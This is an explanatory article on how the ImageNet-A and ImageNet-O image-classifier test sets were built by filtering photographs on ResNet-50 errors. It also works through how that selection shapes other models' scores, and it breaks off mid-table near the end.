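# Adversarial filtering in natural image test sets: how ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O were built and what their scores mean

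## ImageNet, its test sets, and why researchers began keeping only the failures

In adversarial filtering, researchers build a dataset by running a trained model on a large pool of candidate examples and keeping the ones it gets wrong. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O are two collections of photographs built this way. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-A in *Natural Adversarial Examples* and added ImageNet-O in a later version of the paper. Researchers use both to test image classifiers, programs that assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories. Both collections depend on ImageNet, the dataset that researchers have used for more than a decade to train and rank such programs.

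### ImageNet and how researchers score a classifier

ImageNet is a database of photographs organized according to WordNet, an English dictionary database in which each group of synonyms stands for one concept. By August 2014, it held 14,197,122 annotated images under 21,841 concepts, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Researchers call the full collection ImageNet-22K or ImageNet-21K, depending on how they round.

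Most research uses a much smaller part of ImageNet, called ImageNet-1K. Its 1,000 classes are those used in the annual ImageNet competition from 2012 until it ended in 2017. No class contains another, but some are very similar, such as the 120 breeds of dog. ImageNet-1K has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. The organisers did not release the labels of the test images, so nearly everyone reports accuracy on the validation images. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) still does this for the same reason. In this literature, "the ImageNet test set" therefore usually means the 50,000 validation images.

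ImageNet's organisers typed the WordNet synonyms for each class into several image search engines, in English and in translation. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to say whether each result showed the object, and kept a photograph only if a convincing majority said yes. This produced good labels. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five errors. But both the search and the vote plausibly favour pictures in which the object is easy to recognise, even though the instructions told workers to accept clutter and partly hidden objects.

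A classifier for ImageNet-1K turns the pixels of an image into 1,000 raw scores, one per class, which the literature calls logits. A final step, the softmax function, converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_{1000}$ into numbers that behave like probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{1000} e^{z_j}}$$

The value $p_k$ is the classifier's confidence in class $k$, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest confidence. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose predicted class matches the label. The competition also popularised top-5 accuracy, a more lenient measure that counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the five classes with the highest confidence (*The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, 2025).

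Softmax confidence need not match the chance that a classifier is right. A ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a candle in ImageNet-A as a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence. The 1,000 confidence values also always add up to 1, whatever the image shows. ImageNet-1K has no class for verdigris, the green crust that forms on copper, yet a classifier given a photograph of verdigris must still divide all its confidence among classes such as dogs, trucks and mushrooms. It can indicate that the object is unfamiliar only by spreading that confidence thinly across many classes.

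### ResNet-50 as the common reference

ResNet-50 is a convolutional neural network with 50 layers. It passes small learned filters over the image, layer after layer, to pick out progressively larger patterns. Kaiming He and colleagues published the design in 2015. Its distinguishing feature is the residual connection, which adds the input of each block of layers to its output, so the block only has to learn a correction to what it received. This made much deeper networks practical to train.

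*ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) called residual networks the gold standard in numerous publications, the default architecture for studies and the usual baseline for new designs. The ImageNet-A team chose ResNet-50 as the filter model because of its "widespread use", according to *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021), the doctoral thesis of one team member.

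However, "ResNet-50" is the name of an architecture, and two networks with that architecture can differ considerably. Wightman and colleagues changed only the training recipe: more passes through the data, a different loss function, and heavier data augmentation (altered copies of the training images, including blends of two photographs). Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet rose to 80.4%, against 75.3% for the original recipe and 76.1% for the version that ships with the PyTorch software library. When they repeated one of their recipes with 100 different random seeds, the standard deviation was about 0.1 percentage points, so chance in training cannot explain a gap of that size. A dataset built from the errors of "a ResNet-50" is therefore built from the errors of particular networks trained with a particular recipe.

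### The complaint about ordinary test photographs

By the late 2010s the best classifiers scored above 80% on ImageNet, and some researchers described them as superhuman. Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that the scores justified this description, partly because ImageNet test photographs tend to be simple, clear close-ups, unlike many of the scenes a deployed system would have to classify.

They attribute this observation to Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, whose evidence is slightly different. While making a replacement test set, ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues drew three sets of correctly labelled photographs from one pool. The sets differed in how readily human annotators had picked out each photograph as an example of its class. Average accuracy was about 14 percentage points higher on the set with the most obvious examples than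 on the set with the least obvious, so scores depend heavily on how many obvious photographs a test set contains. Recht and colleagues did not establish what makes the other photographs harder, and they listed object size as only one of several hypotheses for later work.

Russakovsky and colleagues, who organised ImageNet, provide better support for the word "close-up". They measured how much of the picture the labelled object fills and found an average of 35.8% across the ImageNet classes, against 24.1% in PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark with 20 classes. However, the 537 ImageNet classes with the smallest objects match the PASCAL figure, so the complaint holds for ImageNet as a whole but is weak for about half of its classes.

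The other reason for doubt is that a classifier can be right because of a spurious cue, a feature that accompanies a class in the training data without being part of the object. Cows, for example, tend to appear on green pasture, so a model that has learned to answer "cow" whenever it detects pasture will be right most of the time. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives examples of how recognition can fail without the pasture. A recognition system identified cows correctly in an Alpine meadow, but its most confident tags for a photograph of cows on a beach were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For another beach photograph, the tags included "mammal" but not "cow". These few hand-picked pictures illustrate the mechanism clearly, but we can't tell from them how often such failures occur.

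Geirhos and colleagues, in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), produced the same effect under controlled conditions. They trained a network on images of simple shapes in which each shape's position also indicated its category. The network learned to classify by position, and its accuracy fell to chance once the experimenters removed that link. Both rules gave the right answer for every training image, so nothing in the images indicated that shape was the intended one.

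An ordinary test set is therefore poor at exposing the problem. If the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, the cows in both stand on grass, and a model that recognises grass scores as well as one that recognises cows. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed removing the photographs that a standard classifier already gets right, so that the cow on the pasture drops out and the cow on the beach stays in. However, this filter depends only on whether the model was right, not on why. It removes photographs in which the model recognised the animal along with those it solved through the background, and it keeps everything the model got wrong, whether because of a misleading background, a tiny object or a mistaken label.

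### Natural and pixel-level adversarial examples

The title *Natural Adversarial Examples* borrows a term from computer security research, where "adversarial example" has the narrower meaning of an input that someone has altered to make a model err. Basart gives the usual definition, in which adding a small disturbance $\epsilon$ to the pixels of an image $x$ produces a new image $x' = x + \epsilon$. The new image is adversarial if the top class of a classifier's output $f(x')$ differs from the top class of $f(x)$. A limit on the size of $\epsilon$ keeps the change hard for a person to see. Under one common standard, no colour value in any pixel may change by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255.

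Such attacks usually require the attacker to alter the digital image before the classifier receives it, which Basart considers largely unrealistic as a security threat. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an attacker can more simply look for an unaltered photograph that the classifier already gets wrong. They call this a natural adversarial example. The photograph is adversarial only in how it was selected, so Basart's thesis mostly uses the more exact phrase "adversarially filtered examples".

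With a pixel-level attack, researchers can compare the altered image with the original, which the model usually classified correctly, and attribute the error to a known change. A natural adversarial example has no such original. When a model labels a photo of a dragonfly beside a yellow shovel "banana", researchers may suspect the shovel, but they need a further experiment to confirm it.

Defences against pixel-level attacks do not appear to help with naturally occurring adversarial images. In adversarial training, a model learns from pixel-level attacks on its own training images and becomes less sensitive to them. Hendrycks and colleagues tested one such model on ImageNet-A, where it scored 1.68%, while a ResNet-50 with ordinary training scored 2.17%. The difference is fewer than 40 photographs, which is too small to show that the defence does harm, but the comparison does rule out a sizeable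 benefit.

### From hard negatives to filtered test sets

The practice of seeking out a model's failures is older than ImageNet. Hendrycks and colleagues trace it to Kah Kay Sung's 1995 thesis on selecting examples for object and pattern detection. A face detector must learn to reject everything that is not a face, but most of that material (sky, walls, grass) is of little use for training. Researchers therefore train the detector, run it on pictures that contain no faces, and add its false alarms to the training data. These false alarms are known as hard negatives, and Basart uses "hard-negative examples" as another name for the images in ImageNet-A. However, detection researchers used the hard examples to improve the model that had failed on them, while ImageNet-A uses them as a test.

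Language researchers made the move from training to testing first. Several studies in 2017 and 2018 found that models could do well on reading and reasoning benchmarks by relying on accidental patterns in the wording. In one case, a classifier could often tell whether a sentence followed from a premise when given only the sentence. Dataset builders responded by using models to screen out questions that could be answered from such patterns. SWAG, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday events, used this method in 2018, and HellaSwag and WinoGrande followed in 2019. According to Basart, nobody had yet used the technique to collect a dataset of images.

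"Natural Adversarial Examples" claims two differences from this earlier work. The first is that filters in language research removed only the easiest items, while the ImageNet-A filter kept only the hardest. This has a large effect on the scores because a language dataset without its easiest questions still contains a range of difficulty, and the filter model can still answer some of the remaining questions. ImageNet-A contains, by design, almost nothing that its filter model could classify correctly.

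The other claimed difference concerns transfer. Basart says that filtered examples transfer when a model that took no part in the filtering performs, on average, about as badly as the filter model did. He reports that AFLite, which he describes as the most used filtering algorithm in language research, does not produce examples that transfer to weaker models. A weaker model can therefore answer questions that a stronger one got wrong, which suggests that the filter selected mistakes peculiar to one model. He supports the claim about language with a single citation, to a 2019 dataset of questions about physical common sense. For images, Hendrycks and colleagues report that the failures transfer to both weaker and stronger models.

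### The two datasets and the questions they raise

ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong, showing objects from 200 of the ImageNet-1K classes. The score is top-1 accuracy, and a good classifier should be able to name every object. ImageNet-O consists of 2,000 images of things that belong to no ImageNet-1K class. Its makers chose them from ImageNet-22K because a ResNet-50 confidently assigned them to ImageNet-1K classes. A good classifier should report low confidence on these images.

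Hendrycks and colleagues found that DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with a different design from the ResNet-50 used as the filter, classified about 2% of ImageNet-A correctly. This suggests that the photographs are difficult for image classifiers in general. But DeiT-base, which uses no convolutions and also learned only from ImageNet-1K, reached 28.2%. The photographs may therefore be especially difficult for networks that resemble a ResNet-50, although DeiT-base also had a different training recipe. Because the builders removed nearly every photograph that one model could classify, it is also unclear how much of a low score reflects a weakness in the model under test and how much follows from the selection.

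## How ImageNet-A was built, step by step

Researchers usually describe ImageNet-A as a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies. The actual rule was stricter. Two ResNet-50s each classified ten crops of every candidate photograph, and one correct answer among those twenty was enough to disqualify it. The team then thinned out the most common mistakes and chose the final images by hand. Written as an algorithm, the procedure has five steps:

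1. Choose 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes.
2. For each class, download photographs that internet users have labelled or tagged with it.
3. Delete a photograph if either ResNet-50 classifies any of its ten crops correctly, or if either gives the correct class more than 15% confidence.
4. Keep at most 15 photographs for each combination of correct class and mistaken answer.
5. Pick out by hand the photographs that clearly show one object from one class.

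Hendrycks and colleagues give counts for a single class, dragonfly:

| Stage | Photographs left | Share of the download | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download from iNaturalist | 81,413 | 100% | – |
| After the two ResNet-50s | 8,925 | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| After the cap of 15 per mistake | 1,452 | 1.8% | 16.3% |
| Chosen by hand | 80 | 0.1% | 5.5% |

About one in a thousand dragonfly photographs made it into the dataset. The proportion may well differ for classes such as toaster or banjo, whose photographs had to come from other websites.

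### Choosing the 200 classes

ImageNet-1K contains many classes that most people could not tell apart, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers, and confusing these is a forgivable error. The team wanted errors that are harder to excuse, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a candle, so it looked for 200 classes among which any confusion would be "egregious" and which still covered most of ImageNet's broad categories.

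The team left out rare classes such as snow leopard, products that have changed a lot since 2012, such as the iPod, vague classes such as spiral, and classes that often appear in the background of other pictures, such as valley. It also avoided classes that overlap, because a photograph of a bee on a honeycomb fits two labels equally well. Its examples of overlap are honeycomb, bee, bee house and bee eater; eraser, pencil sharpener and pencil case; and sink, medicine cabinet, pill bottle and band-aid. The team seems to have kept at most one class from each group, since the final list includes bee but not honeycomb, bee house or bee eater.

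The final list has 75 kinds of animal and 125 other classes, mostly vehicles, musical instruments, household objects and food. Some possible confusions among them are not egregious, because the list includes two similar kinds of lizard (iguana and agama), both banjo and acoustic guitar, and three classes of butterfly. It also includes cliff, which is nearly as much of a backdrop as valley.

These choices make the task easier. Classifiers usually exceed 90% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the 200 classes, whereas the standard PyTorch ResNet-50 reaches 76.1% across all 1,000 classes. The fair baseline for an ImageNet-A score is therefore the 200-class accuracy. Fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, cannot explain a low score, and for the same reason ImageNet-A cannot measure how well a classifier makes them.

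Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues print two incompatible lists of the ImageNet-A classes in *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*. The first contains 31 dog breeds, including toy and standard poodles, and snow leopard, which the team avoided, according to the paper. The second contains five dog breeds and no snow leopard, and is almost identical to the list in the 2019 version of the paper. The second is almost certainly the right one. The first may have come from ImageNet-R, which some of the same researchers built from cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, also 200 in number. Using the wrong list would affect attempts to reproduce the scores, because a classifier restricted to the first list could never answer "toaster", which is on the second.

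### Downloading the candidates

The candidate images came from iNaturalist, where people post and identify wildlife, the photo-sharing site Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo, and possibly other sources, since the paper does not present its list as complete. iNaturalist had millions of labelled animal photographs, and Flickr had even more tagged photographs of objects.

The team needed a pool of this size because ImageNet's own test photographs would have been too few. A classifier that is more than 90% accurate gets, on average, fewer than five of the 50 validation images in each class wrong, and the filter's stricter rules would remove some of those. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some classes would have had no photographs left after the first round.

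ImageNet-A's images come from different sources than ImageNet's, so the two sets would differ even without filtering. The workers' vote used to build ImageNet probably favoured easily recognised objects, whereas iNaturalist users photograph animals wherever they find them, which may be across a pond. Some of ImageNet-A's difficulty may therefore come from the websites rather than the filter.

Tags also introduce errors, and the filter concentrates them. Someone may tag a picture of a pond "dragonfly" because dragonflies live there, even if none is visible. A good classifier will not predict "dragonfly", so the filter will count its prediction as a mistake and keep the photograph. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the 81,413 downloads (814 photographs) showed no dragonfly. Nearly all of them would survive the filter and make up about 9% of the 8,925 remaining photographs. ImageNet-A depends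 on the final human check to remove such photographs.

### Two ResNet-50s, ten crops and a 15% limit

Both filter models first learned from the whole of ImageNet-1K. The team then trained one of them further on the 200 chosen classes alone. It left the other as it was, with 1,000 outputs, but used only the 200 logits that belong to the chosen classes. If $S$ is the set of those 200 classes, the second model's confidence in class $k$ is presumably

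$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{z_j}}$$

which is the ordinary softmax with the other 800 classes missing from the denominator. On ordinary ImageNet photographs of the 200 classes, the two models had similar accuracy.

Dropping the 800 classes makes the filter stricter. A smaller softmax denominator can only raise the confidence in the correct class, so more photographs exceed the 15% limit. Near misses can also become correct answers. For example, ImageNet-1K has a class for damselflies, close relatives of dragonflies, but the 200-class list does not. If a network's top class for a dragonfly photograph was "damselfly", its top class among the remaining 200 may well be "dragonfly". The photographs that pass the filter are ones for which the network gave a higher probability to a quite different class.

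In ten-crop classification, a program cuts five overlapping windows from an image, one at each corner and one in the centre, and adds a mirrored copy of each. Researchers normally average the ten outputs to get a slightly more accurate answer. Hendrycks and colleagues used the crops to disqualify photographs. Write $p_k^{(m)}(x_c)$ for the confidence of model $m$ in class $k$ on crop $c$ of photograph $x$, and $y$ for the correct class. The photograph stays in the pool only if

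$$\arg\max_{k}\; p_k^{(m)}(x_c) \neq y \quad \text{for } m = 1, 2 \text{ and } c = 1, \dots, 10$$

and neither model gives $y$ more than 15% confidence. The paper does not specify whether the 15% limit applies to every crop or to an average over the crops.

The limit excludes many ordinary mistakes. If a model gives "bee" 45% and "dragonfly" 40% for a photograph of a dragonfly, the filter removes the photograph even though the model got it wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted the remaining images to resemble those altered by pixel-level attacks that aim for any wrong answer. Such attacks typically leave the model with little confidence in the correct class. They give no reason for choosing 15%. With 200 classes, a model that spread its confidence evenly would give each class 0.5%, so a photograph can pass the filter even if the model gives the correct class nearly 30 times that much.

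A photograph passed the filter if the models gave its correct class low confidence, whether or not they gave a wrong class high confidence. For example, a dragonfly photograph would pass if the model gave "skunk" 99% confidence, and it would also pass if the model spread its confidence thinly across fifty classes. ImageNet-A therefore contains both images that models misclassify with high confidence and images for which they give every class low confidence.

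The filter tends to keep stable errors. It removes photographs that the models get wrong but would get right after a small shift of the frame. Many of these errors would probably also have disappeared if the team had retrained the same network with a different random seed. The remaining photographs should therefore produce errors in similar networks more reliably than a plain list of one ResNet-50's mistakes would. A network with exactly the same weights as one of the filter models should score close to zero, so the 2.17% that Hendrycks and colleagues report for a ResNet-50 presumably comes from a different training run.

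Still, the twenty answers are far from independent. In the usual set-up each crop covers about three-quarters of the image, so the crops overlap heavily and show almost the same scene. The two models also share an architecture and learned from the same data. Basart calls them "a small ensemble", which normally means that researchers combine the models' outputs into one answer, but here either model's results alone could exclude a photograph. Because the team did not include another kind of model, they could not tell whether a photograph was difficult only for ResNet-50s.

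### At most fifteen photographs for each confusion

Some mistakes were much more common than others. Persian cats that the models mistook for lynxes, for instance, appeared far too often for the team's purposes. The team wanted what it calls a dense confusion matrix, which is a table with a row for each correct class, a column for each predicted class, and few empty cells. It therefore made a shortlist in which each confusion occurred at most 15 times.

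This step removed 7,473 of the 8,925 remaining dragonfly photographs, or 84%, leaving a shortlist of 1,452. No wrong answer could account for more than 15 photographs, so the models must have mistaken dragonflies for at least 97 of the 199 other classes, or about half, assuming that each photograph counted towards only one wrong answer.

The cap makes the errors in ImageNet-A more varied, but it also means that scores aren't weighted by how often each mistake occurs, even within the candidate pool. Suppose 1,000 surviving photographs of Persian cats had been misclassified as "lynx" and 15 as "candle". The cap would leave 15 of each on the shortlist. A new model that had learned to tell Persian cats from lynxes would then gain no more from these photographs than one that had learned to tell them from candles, although it would have solved a far more common problem.

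The cap may have further raised the share of mistagged photographs. Models probably tend to mistake real dragonflies for the same few classes, so the cap removes many of those photographs. Photographs mistagged as dragonflies show many different things, so the models' predictions for them should be spread over many classes, and the cap removes few.

### Selection by graduate students

Graduate students chose the final images for both ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O over several months. The team did not want to rely on the usual annotation methods, because a large share of ImageNet's images contain objects from more than one class, and an annotator who does not know all the classes will miss the second object. The students memorised the classes to spot such cases. According to Basart, a "high-quality" photograph had to show a single, recognisable instance of its class.

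A student might review more than 1,000 images for one class, and the team looked at tens of thousands of candidates in all. The filter favoured photographs that were blurred, mistagged or badly cluttered, and the students were supposed to remove these, so their choices partly reversed its effects. The accuracy of the labels also depends on the students' judgement, because a classifier that identifies an image correctly is marked wrong if they missed a bad label.

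The students chose 80 dragonfly photographs from the shortlist of 1,452. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that hundreds more would have been suitable, so clarity alone did not decide which went in. If "hundreds" means at least 200, the students used fewer than a third of the suitable photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues give no rule for choosing among them. Students who knew what the models had predicted might have preferred the more striking mistakes, or those that seemed easy to explain, and the finished dataset would not reveal this preference.

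The classes also vary in size. The average class has 37.5 photographs, and dragonfly has more than twice that many. Because top-1 accuracy counts every photograph equally, dragonflies account for about 1.1% of the score, compared with 0.5% if all classes were the same size.

### How the description changed between versions

The rules and counts did not change between the version of the paper that added ImageNet-O and the peer-reviewed version of 2021: two ResNet-50s, ten crops, the 15% limit, the cap of 15, and the four dragonfly figures. Only the wording changed, and some of the changes settle questions about how to read the numbers.

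The peer-reviewed version and Basart's thesis both say that the ResNet-50 filter reduced the dragonflies from 81,413 to 8,925. The earlier text mentions only "a basic filter", which a reader could take to mean a check for duplicates or tiny files, in which case the 11.0% that remained would have little to do with the models' errors. The earlier text also calls the 1,452 photographs an "algorithmically suggested" shortlist. The peer-reviewed version calls it "diversified", which connects the drop from 8,925 to 1,452 to the cap on repeated confusions. It adds that the students could have selected hundreds more dragonflies "if time allows", so the size of the class depended partly on how much time the team had.

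Elsewhere the authors replaced "high-quality" with "visually clear" in their outline of the method. Like Basart, they mostly adopted the more exact term "adversarially filtered" for the photographs.

### The distance between ImageNet-A and ImageNet

The peer-reviewed version also introduced a measurement of how far ImageNet-A differs from ImageNet as a whole. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is a measure that researchers devised to compare computer-generated images with real ones. A program passes both sets of images through Inception, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and records the network's internal description of each image as a long list of numbers. It then summarises each set by the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of those lists, and computes

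$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2\,(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term grows as the averages of the two sets move apart, and the second grows as their patterns of variation diverge. Two sets with the same mean and covariance have a distance of zero.

Hendrycks and colleagues found a distance of 50.40 between ImageNet-A and ImageNet's validation images, and 50.25 between ImageNet-A and the test images. The validation and test images were only 0.99 apart. This difference is good evidence that ImageNet-A is not simply the difficult part of the ordinary ImageNet test set.

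Some of the gap may come from sample size and subject matter rather than how the pictures look. FID tends to be higher for small samples, and ImageNet-A is much smaller than either ImageNet set. ImageNet-A also covers only 200 classes. If the ImageNet images in the comparison came from all 1,000, the different mix of subjects would add to the distance even if all the photographs were in the same style.

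The FID of about 50 also combines the effect of the filter with the effects of the sources and the other selection steps. The photographs came from different websites, the filter used two ResNet-50s to remove most of them, the cap changed the mix of what remained, and students picked the final set. An unfiltered random sample of iNaturalist and Flickr photographs might have been nearly as far from ImageNet, or much closer. FID also ignores labels, so a photograph of a dragonfly that Inception represents much like a banana can be close to ImageNet's real bananas and add little to the distance, even though the filter was meant to find such photographs. To isolate the filter's effect, the team would have had to measure the distance from ImageNet to the unfiltered candidate pool, and then from that pool to the photographs that remained after filtering.

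## What selecting on one model's errors does to other models' scores

Hendrycks and colleagues report models' scores on ImageNet-A but not on the unfiltered candidate pool, so readers cannot subtract one from the other to find how much filtering lowered each model's score. A short calculation can still show that the drop depends on the new model's accuracy, the filter model's accuracy, and how often the two models fail on the same photographs.

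### From the pool to the kept images

Suppose that the filter is as simple as possible: one model classifies each photograph in the pool once, and the builders keep the photographs it gets wrong. Write $a_F$ for the filter model's accuracy on the pool and $a_M$ for the accuracy of a new model. For every photograph, let $F$ be 1 if the filter model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $M$ record the same for the new model. The error correlation $\phi$ is the ordinary correlation between these two variables:

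$$\phi = \frac{P(F=1, M=1) - a_F\,a_M}{\sqrt{a_F(1-a_F)\,a_M(1-a_M)}}$$

It equals 1 if the two models succeed and fail on exactly the same photographs, and 0 if the filter model's success or failure on a photograph doesn't help predict the new model's.

The kept images make up a share $1-a_F$ of the pool. To find how many of them the new model gets right, take all the photographs it gets right and subtract those that both models get right. Its score on the kept images is therefore

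$$P(M=1 \mid F=0) = \frac{a_M - P(F=1, M=1)}{1-a_F}$$

Solving the definition of $\phi$ for $P(F=1, M=1)$ and substituting the result gives

$$P(M=1 \mid F=0) = a_M - \phi\,\sqrt{a_M(1-a_M)}\,\sqrt{\frac{a_F}{1-a_F}}$$

The term after the minus sign is a penalty for resembling the filter model. Its last factor is 2 if the filter model gets 80% of the pool right, 3 at 90% and about 4.4 at 95%, so the same resemblance lowers the score more when the filter model is more accurate. If the two models have the same accuracy $a$, the formula simplifies to $a(1-\phi)$.

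Suppose three models each classify 8,000 of the same 10,000 photographs correctly. The first is the filter model, so the test set keeps only the 2,000 photographs it gets wrong, and it scores 0% on them. The second model's errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the filter model's, and it gets 320 of the 2,000 right, or 16%. The third model's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the filter model's, and it gets 800 right, or 40%. The second and third models are equally accurate on the full pool, so the 24-point gap between them reflects only how closely each resembles the filter model. On the 8,000 discarded photographs, the second model scores 96% and the third scores 90%.

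Accuracy on the pool still matters. A model with higher pool accuracy than the filter model must correctly classify some of the images the filter model got wrong, so its score is at least $(a_M - a_F)/(1-a_F)$, where $a_M$ and $a_F$ are the pool accuracies of the new model and the filter model. With a filter model at 80%, a new model at 85% scores at least 25% on the kept images. That minimum is low enough that a more accurate model can still rank below a less accurate one. If the 85% model has a correlation of 0.8 with the filter model, it scores 28%, well below the 80% model whose correlation is 0.5.

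### How alike the errors of ImageNet models are

Whether such gaps arise in practice depends on the value of $\phi$ for real classifiers. Several groups have measured how much models' errors overlap, usually for reasons unrelated to filtering. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) investigated why a decade of reusing the same ImageNet test images had caused so little overfitting. They compared all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet models. On average, the two models in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If models with the same accuracies had made independent errors, the figure would have been 62%.

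Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, turned this kind of comparison into a score that they call error consistency. It is Cohen's $\kappa$, a statistic that social scientists use to check whether two people rate things alike:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_F\,a_M + (1-a_F)(1-a_M)$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which the two models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. They preferred $\kappa$ to a correlation because correlation is a poor measure of agreement in general, but $\kappa$ and $\phi$ are equal when the two models have the same accuracy. The averages that Mania and colleagues report correspond to a $\kappa$ of about 0.6. At that value, a typical model's accuracy on another model's errors would be roughly 40% of its accuracy on the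 whole pool.

The highest consistency that Geirhos and colleagues found was 0.793, between a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121, two convolutional networks with quite different designs. That figure comes from only 160 images resembling line drawings, and both networks were right on less than a quarter of them, so it is weak evidence about ordinary photographs. They also found that two people had an average consistency of 0.33 on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, whereas a ResNet-50 and a person averaged only 0.07. If photographs gave similar values, filtering on a ResNet-50's errors would hardly lower a person's score. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students get about 90% of ImageNet-A right, but the students had already removed photographs that were hard to recognise, so this is not a clean test of that prediction.

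*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) gives a more direct measure. For each pair among the same 66 models, Mania and Sra counted the images that the weaker model got right and the stronger one got wrong. These made up less than 9% of the images in every pair, and less than 5% in 76% of pairs. A ResNet-50 with 76% accuracy gets 24% of the images wrong, so a weaker model from this group could score at most about 38% on those errors (9 divided by 24). In most pairs, the limit would be about 21%.

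The 66 models had much in common because nearly all the best classifiers of the time had learned from ImageNet labels by similar methods. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared a base model, a ResNet-50, with dozens of others to study what happens when training differs more. Their main analysis kept to accuracies between 74% and 78% so that differences in accuracy would not confuse the comparison. For each pair, they report the share $d$ of ImageNet validation images that exactly one of the two models classifies correctly. The share that only the new model classifies correctly is $(d + a_M - a_F)/2$. Dividing that by the base model's error rate gives the new model's score on the base model's errors, and $\phi$ follows from the formula above. The table applies this conversion to six of their models, with the base model's accuracy at 76.2%.

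| New model | Main difference from the base ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy | Score on the base model's errors | $\phi$ | Accuracy when combined with the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Random starting weights | 76.2% | 18% | 0.77 | 77.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | Convolutional design | 75.6% | 21% | 0.71 | 77.7% |
| SimCLR | Training objective | 75.6% | 26% | 0.65 | 78.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | No convolutions | 74.6% | 27% | 0.60 | 78.9% |
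| CLIP-S | Training on captioned web images | 75.7% | 34% | 0.54 | 80.4% |
| ALIGN, zero-shot | Captioned web images, no training on ImageNet labels | 75.5% | 47% | 0.37 | 83.4% |

The six models score within two points of one another on ImageNet, but their scores on the ResNet-50's errors range from 18% to 47%. The correlation falls as the training differs more. Changing settings such as dropout or the learning rate, but keeping the ResNet-50 architecture, mostly leaves it between 0.7 and 0.77. Replacing convolutions with a transformer, as in ViT-B/16, lowers it to 0.60, and learning from captions lowers it further. On about 11% of all images, zero-shot ALIGN is right and the ResNet-50 is wrong, even though ALIGN is slightly weaker. No pair in the older group of 66 exceeded 9%.

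Rankings flip among these real models too. EfficientNet-B3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, scores 80.9% on ImageNet and would score about 34% on the images the ResNet-50 got wrong. Zero-shot ALIGN scores more than five points lower on ImageNet but would score 47% on those images. A zero-shot version of CLIP-S scores only 63.3% on ImageNet but would score 29% on those images, compared with 18% for a retrained ResNet-50.

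Such a score is useful for measuring how much a model could add to a ResNet-50, because an image that the ResNet-50 already gets right leaves nothing to gain. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested this by averaging pairs of models. Adding a second ResNet-50 to the first raised accuracy by about one point, while adding ALIGN raised it by about seven. But someone choosing a single model to run on its own needs to know its accuracy on all the photographs it will be used on, and a ranking by what each model adds to a ResNet-50 can mislead them.

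The correlation also depends on the images. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that CLIP-S did better on classes of human-made things and the ResNet-50 on natural ones. Two models' errors may therefore overlap much more on animals than on tools, so the mix of classes in the pool affects $\phi$. Mislabelled images raise $\phi$ for every pair, since good models tend to fail on them together.

### Why a retrained ResNet-50 scores 2% and not 20%

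The formula fits ImageNet-A poorly if we treat its filter as a single ResNet-50. Suppose the filter model and a new ResNet-50 both get 90% of the pool right, in line with the 89% of dragonfly photographs the filter removed. The new network's 2.17% on ImageNet-A would then require $\phi = 1 - 0.0217/0.9$, or about 0.98. Retraining a ResNet-50 with a different seed gives a $\phi$ of only 0.77 on ImageNet. With that value, the formula predicts a score of 21%, about ten times the actual score.

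The most likely explanation is that the filter was strict, requiring twenty wrong answers for each photograph and low confidence in the correct class. A simple example shows why this matters so much. Suppose a pool of 10,000 photographs contains 8,600 that every ResNet-50 gets right, 600 that every ResNet-50 gets wrong, and 800 that any given ResNet-50 has a 50% chance of getting right. Each ResNet-50 then gets 9,000 photographs right on average, or 90%.

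A filter that checks one answer removes the easy photographs and half the toss-ups. A new ResNet-50 gets half of the remaining 400 toss-ups right, which is 200 of the 1,000 kept photographs, or 20%. The corresponding $\phi$ is 0.78, close to the measured value. If the filter demands several independent wrong answers, each further answer removes another half of the toss-ups and none of the hard photographs:

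| Independent wrong answers required | Toss-ups kept | Hard photographs kept | Score of a new ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 600 | 20.0% |
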